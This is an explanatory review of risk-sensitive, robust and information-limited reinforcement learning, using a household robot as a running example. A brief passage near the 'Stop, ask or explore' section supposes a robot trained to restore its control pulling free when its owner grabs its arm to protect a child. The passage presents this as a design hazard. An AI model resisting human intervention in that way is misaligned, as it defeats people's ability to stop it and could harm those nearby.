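A cautious agent has to base its choices on the lower end of the distribution of returns. Suppose the household robot can clear the table in one trip by carrying a tall stack of plates. With probability 0.9 it succeeds and gets a return of +3, and with probability 0.1 it drops the stack and gets −10. The average return is 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 10 = 1.7. Two careful trips always give +1, so a robot that maximises the average return carries the stack.

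Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average outcome within a chosen worst fraction of outcomes. For the worst 20%, half of that fraction consists of drops and the other half of ordinary successful trips:

CVaR at 20% = (0.1 × (−10) + 0.1 × 3) / 0.2 = −3.5

A robot that maximises CVaR at 20% makes two trips rather than carrying the tall stack. At 10% or below, it counts only the drop and values the stack at −10. As the percentage rises towards 100%, CVaR approaches the ordinary average, and this robot would switch to the tall stack at 65%.

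Textbooks often define CVaR as the average of all outcomes at or below a cut-off. That works when outcomes vary continuously, but here the cut-off for the worst 20% is +3, so averaging everything at or below it would include every outcome and give 1.7.

An agent can also be made cautious by subtracting a penalty for variance, but Mahajan and Seymour object that this penalises good surprises as much as bad ones. For example, a job that yields 0.4 with probability 0.9 and 13.4 with probability 0.1 has the same average and variance as the tall stack, so it receives the same penalty even though it can never produce a loss. CVaR at 20% does distinguish the two, at 0.4 for the job and −3.5 for the stack.

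### Why this is also a robustness guarantee

Suppose that after the robot has been trained, an adversary can multiply the probability of any outcome by up to five, as long as the probabilities still add up to 1. The most harmful change raises the chance of a drop from 0.1 to 0.5 and lowers the chance of success to 0.5. The average return then becomes 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 3 = −3.5, which equals the CVaR at 20%.

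The match holds for any gamble, because if no outcome can become more than five times as likely, the most harmful change is to put all the probability on the worst fifth of outcomes. If a waxed floor makes drops up to five times as likely, the robot's average return won't fall below the value it used when deciding. CVaR therefore specifies both a shift and a limit on the damage, as a robustness claim should.

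*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) extended this result to tasks with many steps. The adversary can change the probabilities at every step, but for CVaR at 20%, the product of its multipliers along any path can be at most five. For example, the adversary can make one slip five times as likely, or two slips each about 2.2 times as likely.

The guarantee doesn't cover accidents that were impossible in training, because multiplying a probability of zero by five still gives zero. In the terms Wibowo and colleagues use, CVaR covers limited changes in the starting states and the dynamics, but not a greasy lens or a change in what the owners care about.

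Chow and colleagues tested the idea on a map of 64 by 53 squares with 80 obstacles. The penalty was 1 for each move and 40 for a collision, which ended the trip. One move in twenty went in a random direction. They computed one policy that minimised the average total penalty and another that minimised CVaR at 11%, which is the average over the worst 11% of outcomes. They then shifted each obstacle by one square with probability 0.5 and ran both policies 400 times across 20 altered maps. The policy that minimised the average failed in more than 120 runs, and the CVaR policy failed in 5. On successful runs, the CVaR policy's average penalty was only about 4% higher (18.9 against 18.1).

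That is a large gain for a small sacrifice. Strictly, though, the guarantee doesn't cover this test, since a shifted obstacle causes collisions in squares where the original map made them impossible. The CVaR policy did well because it stayed farther from obstacles. An ordinary policy with a collision penalty of 400 might have done the same, but Chow and colleagues don't report one. Both policies also started from a complete map, so the experiment didn't test for harm during learning.

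### Caution over many steps

Q-learning works because the best plan from any state doesn't depend on how the agent reached it. *On the Maximization of Long-Run Reward CVaR for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) points out that the usual equations for planning one step at a time fail for CVaR. For example, the worst fifth of days can include hours that aren't among the worst fifth, so applying CVaR to each hour doesn't give the CVaR of the whole day.

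Chow and colleagues solve this by adding the current risk level to the state. If the robot starts at 20% and drops the stack, the adversary has used up its fivefold budget, and the robot goes back to maximising the average. After a successful trip, its risk level falls to about 11%, so it becomes more careful. This is correct for the day as a whole, though an owner might be surprised that the robot becomes less careful after breaking the plates.

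The alternative is to apply CVaR at 20% again at every step. Mahajan and Seymour call the first approach precommitted and the second nested. Over three trips with a tall stack, the average total is 5.1, precommitted CVaR is about −5.9, and nested CVaR is −10.5. The nested value is lower because its adversary can make every drop five times as likely. The gap widens with the number of steps, so on a long task the agent's caution depends on which version the designer uses as well as on the 20% level.

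### Doubting the model, or doubting oneself

CVaR takes the agent's estimates as its starting point. A robust Markov decision process instead starts from the possibility that they are wrong. The designer specifies a set 𝒫 of plausible models of the environment, and the agent looks for the policy with the best result under the worst of them:

V*(s) = max over policies π of min over models p in 𝒫 of V(s; π, p)

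Suppose the robot has dropped 5 stacks in 50 trips. A standard 95% confidence interval puts the true drop rate between about 4% and 21%. In the worst case, 21%, carrying the stack is worth about 0.3, less than the certain +1, so the robot makes two trips. After 50 drops in 500 trips, the interval is about 8% to 13%. Carrying the stack is now worth 1.3 even in the worst case, so the robot carries it. The robot becomes less cautious as evidence accumulates, whereas CVaR at 20% would give −3.5 after any number of trips with the same drop rate.

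The result depends on the set of environments the designer chooses. If the set is too narrow, the true environment may lie outside it. Chow and colleagues note that robust problems are generally computationally intractable unless the adversary can choose separately at each step, an assumption that allows everything to go wrong at once. They cite a proof that nested risk measures are equivalent to this conservative kind of robust problem.

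β-pessimistic Q-learning, which Chris Gaskett proposed in 2003, covers a different kind of failure. Where ordinary Q-learning counts only the best next action, Gaskett's version mixes in the worst:

V(s) = (1 − β) · max Q(s, a) + β · min Q(s, a)

In the robot's kitchen, where the sink is worth 5 and the worktop −20, a β of 0.1 gives a value of 2.5 and a β of 0.2 gives 0. Giving the worst action more weight protects an agent that may not be able to carry out its own plans, perhaps because its gripper sticks or someone else takes over the controls. The protection is crude because the worst action counts even if the agent would never take it, so adding a knife drawer could make the whole kitchen look dangerous.

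So the methods suit different problems. A robot that has accurate estimates but works in a risky kitchen needs CVaR, one with little data needs a set of models, and one with an unreliable arm has a reason to use β.

### Robustness to noise without caution

Distributional agents have also shown robustness to noisy observations. In *Exploring the Training Robustness of Distributional Reinforcement Learning against Noisy State Observations*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2021) corrupted what agents observed during training, either at random or in the way that would do most harm, but left the environment unchanged. Across simple control tasks, simulated robots and Atari games, distributional agents were less vulnerable than agents that learned averages.

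Their explanation is about the size of the agent's corrections, not about bad outcomes. An ordinary agent learns by reducing a squared error, so a badly distorted observation can produce a huge error and an equally huge correction. An agent that learns probabilities for a fixed set of bins can't be wrong by more than 1 about any of them, which limits the correction. The proof of this limit applies to the version with bins, and other distributional algorithms use different errors.

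These results therefore aren't evidence that weighing bad outcomes more heavily makes an agent robust, since the agents still chose actions by their average outcome. They suggest that a more stable error signal helps, which an engineer could also try to get by capping the corrections of an ordinary agent. *A Comparative Analysis of Expected and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that almost all the evidence for distributional learning came from deep neural networks, and that it was unclear whether the benefits would appear in simpler settings.

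### Rare outcomes and too much pessimism

An agent has to estimate bad outcomes before it can weigh them, and it sees few of them. If an accident happens on average once in 1,000 trips, a robot has about a 37% chance of completing its first 1,000 trips without one, which would leave it with no accidents to weigh.

Even for accidents that do happen, CVaR magnifies errors in the estimates. If p is the chance of dropping the stack, the average return is 3 − 13p, and CVaR at 20% is 3 − 65p for any p up to 0.2. After 50 trips, the standard error of p is about 0.04, which makes the average uncertain by about 0.6 and the CVaR by about 2.8. The error is five times as large because CVaR gives accidents five times the weight. A more cautious robot therefore needs more data, and collecting those data means more accidents unless the robot can learn in simulation.

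Too much pessimism also causes problems, and psychologists have used these same algorithms to describe them. In 2020, Sam Zorowitz, Ida Momennejad and Nathaniel Daw used β-pessimistic learning to model anxiety. In their account, an anxious person expects that they will fail to avoid danger later, even when avoiding it would be easy.

In a corridor that leads to a harm of −20, an agent can turn back at each step, which is worth 0, or continue. An ordinary Q-learner gives every position a value of 0, because it can always turn back. With pessimism β, and ignoring discounting, the value n choices before the harm is −20βⁿ. Five choices away, that is −0.6 for β = 0.5 and −11.8 for β = 0.9. Even positions far from the harm therefore have negative values, and the agent avoids the corridor altogether. According to Mahajan and Seymour, this is how the model accounts for exaggerated threat appraisals,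 fear that generalises too widely and persistent avoidance.

Christopher Gagne and Peter Dayan used CVaR instead. In *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (2021), they applied it to existing data from a task in which people make two choices in a row, and Mahajan and Seymour report that many participants turned out to be highly risk-averse. In later work, Gagne and Dayan combined CVaR with memory replay to model worry and rumination. These models show that pessimistic objectives can produce behaviour that resembles anxiety, but not that anxious people compute anything like CVaR.

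Mahajan and Seymour call for experiments that separate pessimism about future control from sensitivity to the worst outcomes. One such experiment could remove the dangerous choices but keep the chance of a bad outcome, as on a fairground ride where the passenger has no controls. The β-pessimist would then have no reason to be cautious about its own mistakes, while an agent that maximises CVaR would be as cautious as before.

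A strong aversion to risk is harder to separate from a belief that danger is likely. Tingke Shen and Dayan modelled how mice approach an unfamiliar object, and they needed both the CVaR fraction and the animal's prior beliefs about hazards to capture the range from brave to timid. The adversary's arithmetic shows why the two are easy to confuse. A robot that uses CVaR at 20% and believes it drops one stack in ten values the tall stack at −3.5, and so does a robot that maximises the average but believes it drops one stack in two. Both will make two trips. If they practise with plastic plates and drop one stack in ten, only the second robot will switch to the tall stack.

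## Can an agent tell when its actions have stopped working?

When an agent keeps failing, it may be choosing badly or its choices may have little effect, and the right response depends on which it is. Sandbrink and Summerfield (2024), in *Modelling cognitive flexibility with deep neural networks*, illustrate this difficulty with a tennis player who keeps missing her serve. She should practise more if her technique is at fault, but practice won't help if a gusting wind is carrying the ball off course.

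Caution alone doesn't tell an agent that its actions have stopped working. A household robot that gives extra weight to its worst outcomes will react to a run of dropped plates by carrying fewer at a time, but if its gripper has come loose, it will drop those too. The robot needs to estimate controllability, which is how far its actions determine what happens next, and adjust its behaviour to that estimate. Metacontrol is psychologists' term for this kind of regulation, in which an agent decides how much effort to put into control or which control process to rely on.

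Kai Sandbrink, Laurence Hunt and Christopher Summerfield compared people with artificial agents on a task that requires metacontrol. Their study appeared in PNAS in March 2026, after a 2024 preprint titled *Understanding human meta-control and its pathologies using deep neural networks*. The task description below is based on Sandbrink and Summerfield's article, which covers the experiments as they stood in 2023.

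### Training on many tasks at once

The agents in the study learned by meta-reinforcement learning, in which an agent practises on many related tasks so that it can learn a new one quickly. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the example of a robot that has to find things in an unfamiliar kitchen. Learning from scratch would take too long, and it could be dangerous because the robot would begin by moving at random. A robot that has trained in many kitchens can learn a good way to explore kitchens in general.

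A common design is a neural network with a memory that carries information from one step to the next. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm slowly adjusts the network's connections over many tasks. Within a single task, the connections can stay fixed while the network adapts using only its memory. Sandbrink and Summerfield give the example of a network that learns to recall the item it saw either two or four steps ago. It can then recall the item from three steps ago without further training, because it infers the new task from the first few trials. The training tasks act like prior beliefs about new tasks, so the network may adapt badly to a task unlike any of them.

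### Observe or bet

In the observe-or-bet task, the player faces slot machines that pay out at different rates. On each trial the player either observes a machine's outcome without being paid, or bets on a machine and is paid without seeing the result. Observing uses up a turn but helps with later bets.

Sandbrink and colleagues varied controllability by giving each block of trials a fixed probability that the game would randomly change the player's bet. If the game always changes the bet, the player has no control (Sandbrink and Summerfield call this zero efficacy), and observing is pointless.

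An example with invented numbers shows how observing can raise a player's score with full control but lower it with none. Suppose a block has 50 trials and two machines, one giving a point 80% of the time and the other 20%, and each observation points to the better machine with probability 0.8. A player who observes three times and goes with the majority will pick the better machine about 90% of the time. With full control, the remaining 47 bets earn about 34.7 points on average, compared with 25 from betting at random on all 50 trials. With no control, every bet earns half a point on average, so the player who observes three times gets 23.5 points and the one who never observes gets 25.

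The baseline agent, a network with a memory, learned from reward alone. Its training made actions more likely if higher rewards followed them. Although it had practised on blocks with many levels of control, it failed to adjust how often it observed to suit the level in the current block.

The other agent had one additional output that learned to predict how often its choices would fail to take effect. Sandbrink and colleagues call such a failure an action prediction error, a mismatch between the action an agent chose and the one that took place. (Some neuroscientists use the same term for the gap between an action and what habit would have predicted.) The part of the network that chose actions received the predicted failure rate along with the contents of the memory. This agent did adapt to the level of control, and its behaviour closely resembled that of the human volunteers.

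The same difference appeared in a task that added an option called "sleep", which raised the player's efficacy. In this task, players have more reason to seek control when they have little of it, the reverse of the original task. The agent with the additional output succeeded again, so it hadn't simply learned to do less whenever its actions failed.

### Why reward taught the baseline so little

Sandbrink and Summerfield examined the memory of both networks. In the successful agent, the two main patterns of variation in the memory's activity represented the level of control. The memory of the agent trained only on reward did not represent it. They suggest that representing control lets the network assign credit differently when something goes wrong. Without this representation, an agent that bets on the left machine and wins because the game played the right-hand one instead will become more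 likely to bet on the left.

The baseline may also fail because reward gives it little evidence that it should adapt. With the invented payoffs, an agent that always observes three times does well in most blocks, and even in a block with no control it loses only 1.5 points compared with never observing. The standard deviation from luck alone in such a block is about 3.4 points. A mismatch between the machine the agent chose and the machine the game played is more direct evidence about control. The payoffs in the real experiment may have created a stronger incentive to adapt, so this is only a possible explanation.

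Sandbrink, Hunt and Summerfield report that their agents could solve the task only when they explicitly predicted action prediction errors. This result applies to the networks they trained, and a larger network or one with stronger incentives might solve it with reward alone. Meta-reinforcement learning can teach an agent to regulate some of its own processing. *Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits* describes a network that learned when to take "mental actions", which leave the environment unchanged but produce information for a decision. The computations it selected were consistent with where people look.

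People may estimate control by a slightly different method. Ligneul, Mainen and colleagues, in *Stress-sensitive inference of task controllability*, conclude that people compare two models of their surroundings. An "actor" model uses the person's own actions to predict what happens next, and a simpler "spectator" model leaves them out. The estimate of control depends on how much better the actor predicts:

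control ≈ |δ of the spectator| − |δ of the actor|

Activity in the striatum and medial prefrontal cortex followed the difference between the two models' errors.

This comparison separates control from predictability, which Gehring and Precup's controllability bonus does not. A robot whose wheels always spin without moving it would score zero, because the spectator also predicts perfectly that it will stay still.

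### Agents that misjudge their control

Sandbrink, Hunt and Summerfield also trained agents to overestimate or underestimate controllability. In the observe-or-bet task, an agent that underestimates its control would be expected to stop observing too soon, while one that overestimates it would be expected to keep checking the machines even when it can't use what it learns.

They compared these agents with people who filled in transdiagnostic questionnaires, which measure traits that cut across psychiatric diagnoses. For example, *Characterizing a psychiatric symptom dimension related to deficits in goal-directed control* derived three such traits from nine questionnaires. One of them, compulsive behaviour and intrusive thought, was based mainly on questions about obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), eating disorders and addiction.

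The agents' behaviour partly matched that of people who reported depressive, anxious or compulsive traits, although the preprint's abstract had reported a match without qualification. In *Training neural networks to control themselves*, a talk about the early work, Summerfield (2023) mentioned a resemblance only to depression and OCD.

These results make it plausible that misjudging control contributes to such traits, but similar behaviour can have other causes. For example, someone who finds observing tedious will also stop early, even if they judge their control accurately. The β-pessimistic model of anxiety also involves low expectations of control, but over future choices, whereas Sandbrink and colleagues manipulated the agent's estimate of how well its actions work now.

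The experiment shows that a wrong estimate of control can do harm. For example, a faulty joint sensor that keeps reporting slips could make a robot behave as if its working arm were broken.

### Choosing between habits and plans

Most research on metacontrol is about a different decision, called arbitration, which determines whether habit (the model-free system) or planning (the model-based system) controls behaviour when the two disagree.

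Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan proposed in 2005 that uncertainty determines whether planning or habit controls behaviour. *The prefrontal cortex and (uniquely) human cooperation* summarises their idea as giving control to the system with the least uncertain predictions. Planning makes better use of limited experience, so it should dominate early on, and habits should take over as they become accurate. This would explain why a rat with little training stops pressing a lever for food it has come to dislike, while a heavily trained rat may continue.

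In 2014 Sang Wan Lee, Shinsuke Shimojo and John O'Doherty proposed a version in which the brain tracks how reliable each system has recently been. Both systems then contribute to the value of an action:

Q(s, a) = w · Q_MB(s, a) + (1 − w) · Q_MF(s, a)

MB is the model-based system, or planner, and MF is the model-free system, or habit. The weight w moves towards 1 when the planner has been more reliable and towards 0 when habit has. *Model-based and model-free pain avoidance learning* and *Neurocomputational model of compulsivity* both use this scheme and estimate reliability from two kinds of error. The model-free system's error is the usual reward prediction error, and its uncertainty comes from associability, the same running average of surprise that sets the strength of fear in Mahajan and colleagues' agent. The planner's error is one minus the probability it gave to the state that actually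 followed, so a probability of 0.7 gives an error of 0.3.

Suppose a sofa now blocks the hallway, and the household robot has run into it once. Habit's values are still 2 for the hallway and 0.5 for the living-room route, while the planner's are −1 and 1. If the planner's weight, w, is 0.4, the hallway scores 0.8 and the living room 0.7, so the robot tries the hallway again. Further collisions make habit less reliable, which raises w. Once w reaches two thirds, the hallway scores 0 and the living room about 0.83, so the robot switches routes even if habit's values have barely changed.

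Reliability probably isn't the only factor in people. In *Task complexity interacts with state-space uncertainty in the arbitration*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2019) found that the effect of uncertainty depends on how complex the task is. Ershadmanesh, Rajabi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Noradrenergic and Dopaminergic modulation of meta-cognition and meta-control* that low confidence might favour planning, which gets more out of limited data, or count against it, because a planner can tell when its own model is poor. In their experiment, propranolol, a drug that weakens the effects of noradrenaline, increased model-based choices in 30 volunteers. It also seemed to make them worse at judging whether their answers were right in a separate visual task, though the statistical support was weak (81% of the estimates pointed that way). Planning and knowing when to trust one's decisions may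 therefore be separate abilities.

### Artificial agents that arbitrate

*Importance of prefrontal meta control in human-like reinforcement learning* (Lee, Leibo and colleagues, 2022) argues that artificial agents should arbitrate too, because an agent that can tell when to plan could keep much of planning's flexibility with less computation. The paper also reports evidence against simply preferring planning. It isn't clear that model-based agents always learn a single task from less experience, and one model-free agent pursued goals it had never met in training.

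An agent called Meta-Dyna puts the proposal into practice. *Prefrontal meta-control incorporating mental simulation enhances the adaptivity of reinforcement learning agents* describes tests on three tasks:

- a two-stage decision task that psychologists use to tell habits from plans
- a grid world that tests how rapidly an agent adapts
- a version of the video game Pong with uncertain outcomes and frequent changes of goal

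Meta-Dyna earned a higher average reward than the baseline reinforcement-learning algorithms, made the best choice more often and needed fewer trials to succeed.

These are the conditions in which arbitration ought to help, so the results support the proposal but don't show how far it extends. Meta-Dyna can also simulate experience, so its advantage over standard algorithms may not come from the arbitration rule. A stricter test would compare Meta-Dyna with a copy whose w is fixed at the best single value, much as Mahajan and colleagues compared flexible fear with fixed fear.

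An agent also can't use arbitration to detect that it has lost control. Suppose the motor in the robot's arm burns out. After a few attempts, the robot's model correctly predicts that the command to lift will leave the plate on the table. The planner's errors fall to zero, so the arbitration rule treats it as completely reliable.

A good planner may not need a separate warning in this case, since its calculations show that lifting is useless. But the robot might have to learn this again for cups, pans and laundry. A general estimate of control would let it conclude from the plates that its arm doesn't work.

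### A cognitive idea or an extra training signal?

Engineers often have a network predict something besides reward, because this can improve what the network learns about its surroundings. The additional output in Sandbrink and colleagues' agent is such a prediction, known as an auxiliary task, and an engineer might have added it without reading any neuroscience. Control engineers routinely detect faults by comparing what they told a machine to do with what it did.

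The study provides some evidence that the content of the prediction matters. When Sandbrink and colleagues biased the agent's estimate of its control, its behaviour became distorted. This would be less likely if the additional output helped only by enriching the network's memory. Several changes to the agent would test the point further.

| Change to the agent | What the result would show |
|---|---|
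| The additional output predicts the next payout instead of failed choices | If the agent still adapts, a general training signal is enough |
| The output learns as before, but the part that chooses actions no longer receives it | If the agent still adapts, the benefit comes from what the training does to the memory |
| The baseline receives the true level of control as an input | If it still fails, its problem is using the information, not inferring it |

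Changing what the output predicts is the deciding test, because it keeps network size and the amount of additional training the same. The alternative target should be about as hard to predict as the original, and testing several would be better than testing one. Sandbrink released the code with the preprint, so other researchers can run these comparisons.

The tests should also include blocks in which the level of reward doesn't match the level of control, since an agent might otherwise treat low reward as a sign of low control. *The resource elasticity of control* shows one way to do this. In studies with 264 and 250 participants, people tried to board a train or plane to reach a treasure. If they failed to board, they had to walk to the nearest location, which held the treasure on 20% of trials, so they could be rewarded even when they failed to control the journey.

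A related experiment has the same problem of interpretation. Österdiekhoff, Heinrich and colleagues (2026), in *Giving AI agents a sense of control facilitates reinforcement learning*, built an agent that looks after two spaceships, each collecting asteroids, but can see and steer only one at a time. Its "sense of control" combines prediction error with what they call need for control:

need for control = predicted reward if the agent steers − predicted reward if it doesn't

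The tests covered ten combinations of difficulty and steering noise. With the sense of control, the agent collected more asteroids, switched ships more often and prioritized the harder task. Österdiekhoff and colleagues describe some of its performance as superhuman. But both parts of the signal come from an internal model that predicts what each ship will do, and an agent that received the same predictions in another form might switch ships equally well. An engineer deciding which machine needs attention would also calculate something close to the need for control anyway.

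There is a moderately good case that cognitive science helped in choosing the signal, but only a weak case that it contributed anything more. Sandbrink and colleagues drew on research on error monitoring in the brain to identify a quantity that their network hadn't learned to represent from reward alone. Nothing in their results requires the rest of the agent to resemble a brain.

### Stop, ask or explore

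In the observe-or-bet task, the best response to losing all control is to stop observing and keep betting. That makes sense with slot machines, where a useless bet does no harm, but a robot with a loose gripper shouldn't keep lifting plates. Its designer has to provide other options, such as stopping or asking for help, and decide how much each is worth.

Suppose a successful trip with the plates is worth 3 and dropping them is worth −10. If e is the probability that the lift works, trying is worth 13e − 10 on average. Leaving the plates on the table is worth 0, and asking the owner to help is worth 1 after allowing for the interruption. The robot should lift the plates only if 13e − 10 is more than 1, which means e must be above about 85%.

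After an unexpected slip, the robot might assign equal probability to the gripper being fine (e = 0.95) and being loose (e = 0.2). Trying to carry the plates immediately is worth about −2.5. Suppose squeezing a plastic cup carries a penalty of 0.2 and reveals whether the gripper is loose. The robot can then test the gripper first and either carry the plates or ask for help, depending on the result. That plan is worth about 1.5, more than asking immediately. Exploring is therefore the best first step here, but only because it doesn't risk a plate.

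More practice makes sense if the test shows that skill is the problem. Sandbrink and Summerfield describe rats learning a difficult visual task that at first spent longer on each judgement than would have maximised their immediate reward, but got more reward over the whole task. A worn gripper won't improve with practice, so the robot should ask for a repair.

An agent can safely stop acting only if the situation stays safe without it. The "need for control" described by Österdiekhoff and colleagues is useful here because it compares steering with doing nothing. A robot beside a table can wait, but a driving system can't stop steering in a bend. It therefore has to ask for help while it still has enough control to keep the car on the road until someone takes over.

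A person can also take control away from an agent on purpose. If the owner grabs the robot's arm to keep it away from a child, the robot's commands fail as they would with a broken motor. An agent that has learned to restore its efficacy, as in the "sleep" task, might try to pull free. To prevent that, the designer has to make the robot treat a person's intervention as an instruction to stop, which a measure of failed actions can't do by itself.

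## Do agents that use less information hold up better?

Estimating its own control gives a robot more to keep track of, but researchers have also tried making an agent's choices depend on less information. Suppose the household robot trained in a kitchen with green tiles and learned to slow down whenever it saw green near the floor. In a kitchen with white tiles, it would behave differently for no good reason. If its choices didn't depend on the color of the tiles, changing the color wouldn't affect its behavior. Psychologists have found signs that people limit how much of a situation they take into account, and engineers have built agents that do something similar.

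### People fall back on the usual answer

In *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression*, Lai and Gershman (2024) asked 200 people to learn online which of three keys to press for each of three pictures. In one task, two of the pictures each had two keys that always earned a reward. One of these keys was also the only right answer for the third picture. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent gains nothing by preferring one of two keys that earn equal rewards, but people more often chose the key shared with the third picture.

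In another task, one picture appeared on 60% of trials. When people made mistakes on the other pictures, they tended to press the key that was right for the common one, although the other wrong key was no worse a choice. In a third task, Lai and Gershman cut the time limit from two seconds to one. People's choices then depended less on the picture, and they pressed the generally useful key more often for pictures where it was wrong. These biases were modest, between 0.15 and 0.34 standard deviations.

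Lai and Gershman attribute the results to policy compression. People act as if they were trying to limit how much information about the situation they use, so they lean towards actions that are often right in other situations. Two learning models without this pressure did not predict the biases. A simple tendency to repeat frequent key presses would produce a similar bias, but it wouldn't by itself explain why the bias grows when people have less time.

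### A price for every bit

The theory measures information use by the mutual information between states and actions, which is how much knowing the situation helps someone guess the action. It is zero if the agent behaves the same way everywhere. If two equally common situations always lead to two different actions, it is one bit, the content of one yes-or-no answer. In general:

I(S; A) = Σ P(s) Σ π(a | s) · log₂[π(a | s) / P(a)]

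The outer sum is over states and the inner sum is over actions. P(s) is how often each state occurs, π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s, and P(a) is how often the agent takes that action overall.

Suppose the agent pays a price λ for each bit. It then maximises the average value of its actions minus λ × I(S; A). At the best policy, moving a little probability from one action to another can't help, so Q(s, a) − λ · log₂[π(a | s) / P(a)] must be equal for all the actions it uses in a state. Rearranging gives:

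π(a | s) ∝ P(a) · 2^(Q(s, a)/λ)

The agent starts from a default habit, P(a), and doubles an action's weight for every λ of value the action has. The habit is the average of the policy over all states, so an algorithm has to update the two in turn until the habit equals that average. Lai and Gershman limit the total number of bits instead of penalizing each bit, which leads to the same rule.

Suppose the household robot picks up dishes that are either dirty or clean and puts each one in the sink or the cupboard. It earns 1 for the right place and 0 for the wrong place, minus 0.25 for each bit of information it uses. Since 1/0.25 = 4, the right action's weight grows by a factor of 2⁴ = 16. If dirty and clean dishes are equally common, the robot's default is to choose the sink and the cupboard equally often, so it puts 16 out of 17 dishes, or 94%, in the right place.

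If 80% of the dishes are dirty, the robot's default shifts to choosing the sink 84% of the time. It then puts almost 99% of dirty dishes in the sink, but also about 25% of clean ones. Its mistakes fall mostly on the less common case, as people's did. When the penalty on using information is 0.5 or more, it puts every dish in the sink. *On Policy Stochasticity in Mutual Information Optimal Control of Linear Systems* (Enami and Kashima, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, the best policy for a class of linear control problems also ignores the state and follows a plan fixed in advance.

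### Paying only for surprises

A robot that has just put a glass in the sink doesn't need to look closely to know that the glass is there. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *Robust Predictable Control*, built an agent that takes advantage of this. It has three parts:

- an encoder, which turns each observation into an internal code z
- a predictive model, which forecasts the next code from the current code and action
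- a policy, which chooses actions from the code alone

If s′ is the next state and z′ its code, the agent pays λ times:

log₂ φ(z′ | s′) − log₂ m(z′ | z, a)

Here φ is the probability the encoder gives to the code, and m is the probability the model gave it beforehand. If an observation provides five bits and the model had already predicted four of them, the penalty counts only one. Training raises or lowers the penalty weight λ to keep the agent within a chosen limit on bits, using the same Lagrangian method that can limit broken glasses.

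Limiting the information an agent can use changes where it goes as well as what it notices, because it needs less information in predictable places. In a simulated driving task, agents with tighter limits overtook fewer cars. When Eysenbach and colleagues disabled overtaking, an agent with a tight limit stayed more than 30 metres behind the car in front, where it needed fewer bits than it would have within about 15 metres. The limit didn't replace a penalty for harm, even though it led to behaviour that looks cautious. In the overtaking task, the agent at first crashed often, and Eysenbach and colleagues had to add a penalty of 50 for each crash.

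Eysenbach and colleagues derived the method from information theory, including a data-compression technique called bits-back coding, rather than from experiments on people. Its similarity to policy compression is the kind of convergence Gershman recommends looking for.

### Blind, heavy and slippery robots

On a simulated walking robot limited to 0.3 bits per observation, Robust Predictable Control (RPC) achieved a return of 3,562. A recurrent network with an information limit achieved 1,978, and methods that compressed each observation separately achieved about 530. Prediction therefore greatly reduces the return an agent loses when its information is limited. Eysenbach and colleagues tested robustness separately, by changing the conditions after training.

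| What changed | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Observations went missing at random | Ordinary policies that filled the gaps with a learned model, and a recurrent network with an information limit | All did about equally well with nothing missing, and RPC did better when many observations were missing |
| An adversary nudged a four-legged robot's state | An uncompressed policy | RPC withstood larger nudges |
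| An adversary altered every observation | RPC with larger budgets | Smaller budgets gave higher returns |
| The four-legged robot became heavier, or the friction lower | An uncompressed policy | RPC coped better with large changes |

None of the agents had trained with missing observations, so removing them was a distribution shift. The nudges flipped over four-legged robots that used three or more bits per observation, while those that used fewer stayed upright. Testing several kinds of change was worthwhile because an agent's robustness can differ even between two changes to the same part of the interaction, as Wibowo and colleagues point out.

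The comparisons are weaker evidence on whether compression is the best way to get these gains. For changes in weight and friction, Eysenbach and colleagues compared compressed policies with an uncompressed one, not with one trained for robustness, and they don't claim that compression is the best method. They also used much larger changes than earlier studies, because ordinary agents already coped with smaller ones. Policies that used few bits often got less reward on the original task, which they consider probably unavoidable.

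They also tested whether the codes help with new tasks. After a simulated robot arm had learned to push an object to different places, searching over one or two codes was enough to make it push the object around a wall, press a button or open a drawer. This was faster than training SAC from scratch, although SAC eventually did better on the wall task.

One of their theorems concerns an agent that stops looking altogether and acts on its model's predictions:

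return when blind ≥ return when seeing − R_max · √(C/2)

R_max is the largest possible return and C is the information budget for the whole episode. With C = 0.02, an agent that goes blind loses at most a tenth of R_max. Once C reaches 2, the bound allows the agent to lose all of R_max, so it guarantees nothing. An agent that uses 0.1 bits at each of 100 steps uses 10 bits in total, which is already past that point. A companion result shows that training on a logarithm of the reward, minus the information cost, raises a lower bound on the blind agent's return.

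Another theorem bounds the probability that the agent's return in a randomly drawn environment differs much from its average return. The bound gets tighter as the agent uses fewer bits, but it applies only if the new environment comes from the same distribution as the training environments. Neither theorem covers a heavier body or a slippery floor, so the evidence for robustness to those changes comes from the experiments.

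### Predictable movements

Walking and running repeat the same movements, so a short description can cover a long stretch of them. Saanum, Éltető and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with Simple Sequence Priors*, give the agent a preference for action sequences that compress well. They tried two ways of measuring this:

- SPAC trains a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, to predict the next action from the previous ones. The agent pays less for actions that the transformer finds likely.
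- LZ-SAC uses LZ4, an ordinary file-compression program that replaces a repeated stretch of data with a reference to its earlier copy. The agent pays for the number of extra symbols each new action adds to the compressed file.

LZ4 doesn't need training, so it can reward repetition from the start. LZ-SAC learned faster than SAC on most of eight simulated control tasks and matched it on the rest. SPAC found simpler movements, sometimes holding a joint at a constant setting, but on several tasks its return was only about 75% of LZ-SAC's.

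Saanum and colleagues then added random noise to the observations at seven strengths. LZ-SAC had the highest average return at every strength, and they describe it as the most robust agent. But its return fell to 28% of the noise-free level, while SAC's fell to 30%. If robustness means retaining performance, LZ-SAC was no more robust than SAC. It did better under noise largely because it did better without noise. SPAC lost a smaller percentage but started from a lower return.

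The action sequences were useful even without observations. After 15 normal actions, Saanum and colleagues had the transformer or LZ4 continue the sequence from those actions alone. The transformer usually did best, and LZ4 came close on running tasks, where repeating the last few movements is a sensible plan. On a swimming task, the transformer did worse than random actions until it had 25 actions to start from.

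*Maximum Total Correlation Reinforcement Learning* (You, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to the whole trajectory. Its agent seeks behaviour in which the states and actions take much less space to describe together than separately. On simulated robots, the researchers report that it was more robust than SAC, RPC, LZ-SAC and SPAC to noisy observations, noisy actions and changed dynamics, and got higher returns on the original tasks. They ran RPC both with its original code and in the same software as their method, so differences in programming are less likely to explain the result.

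### Habit as a short description

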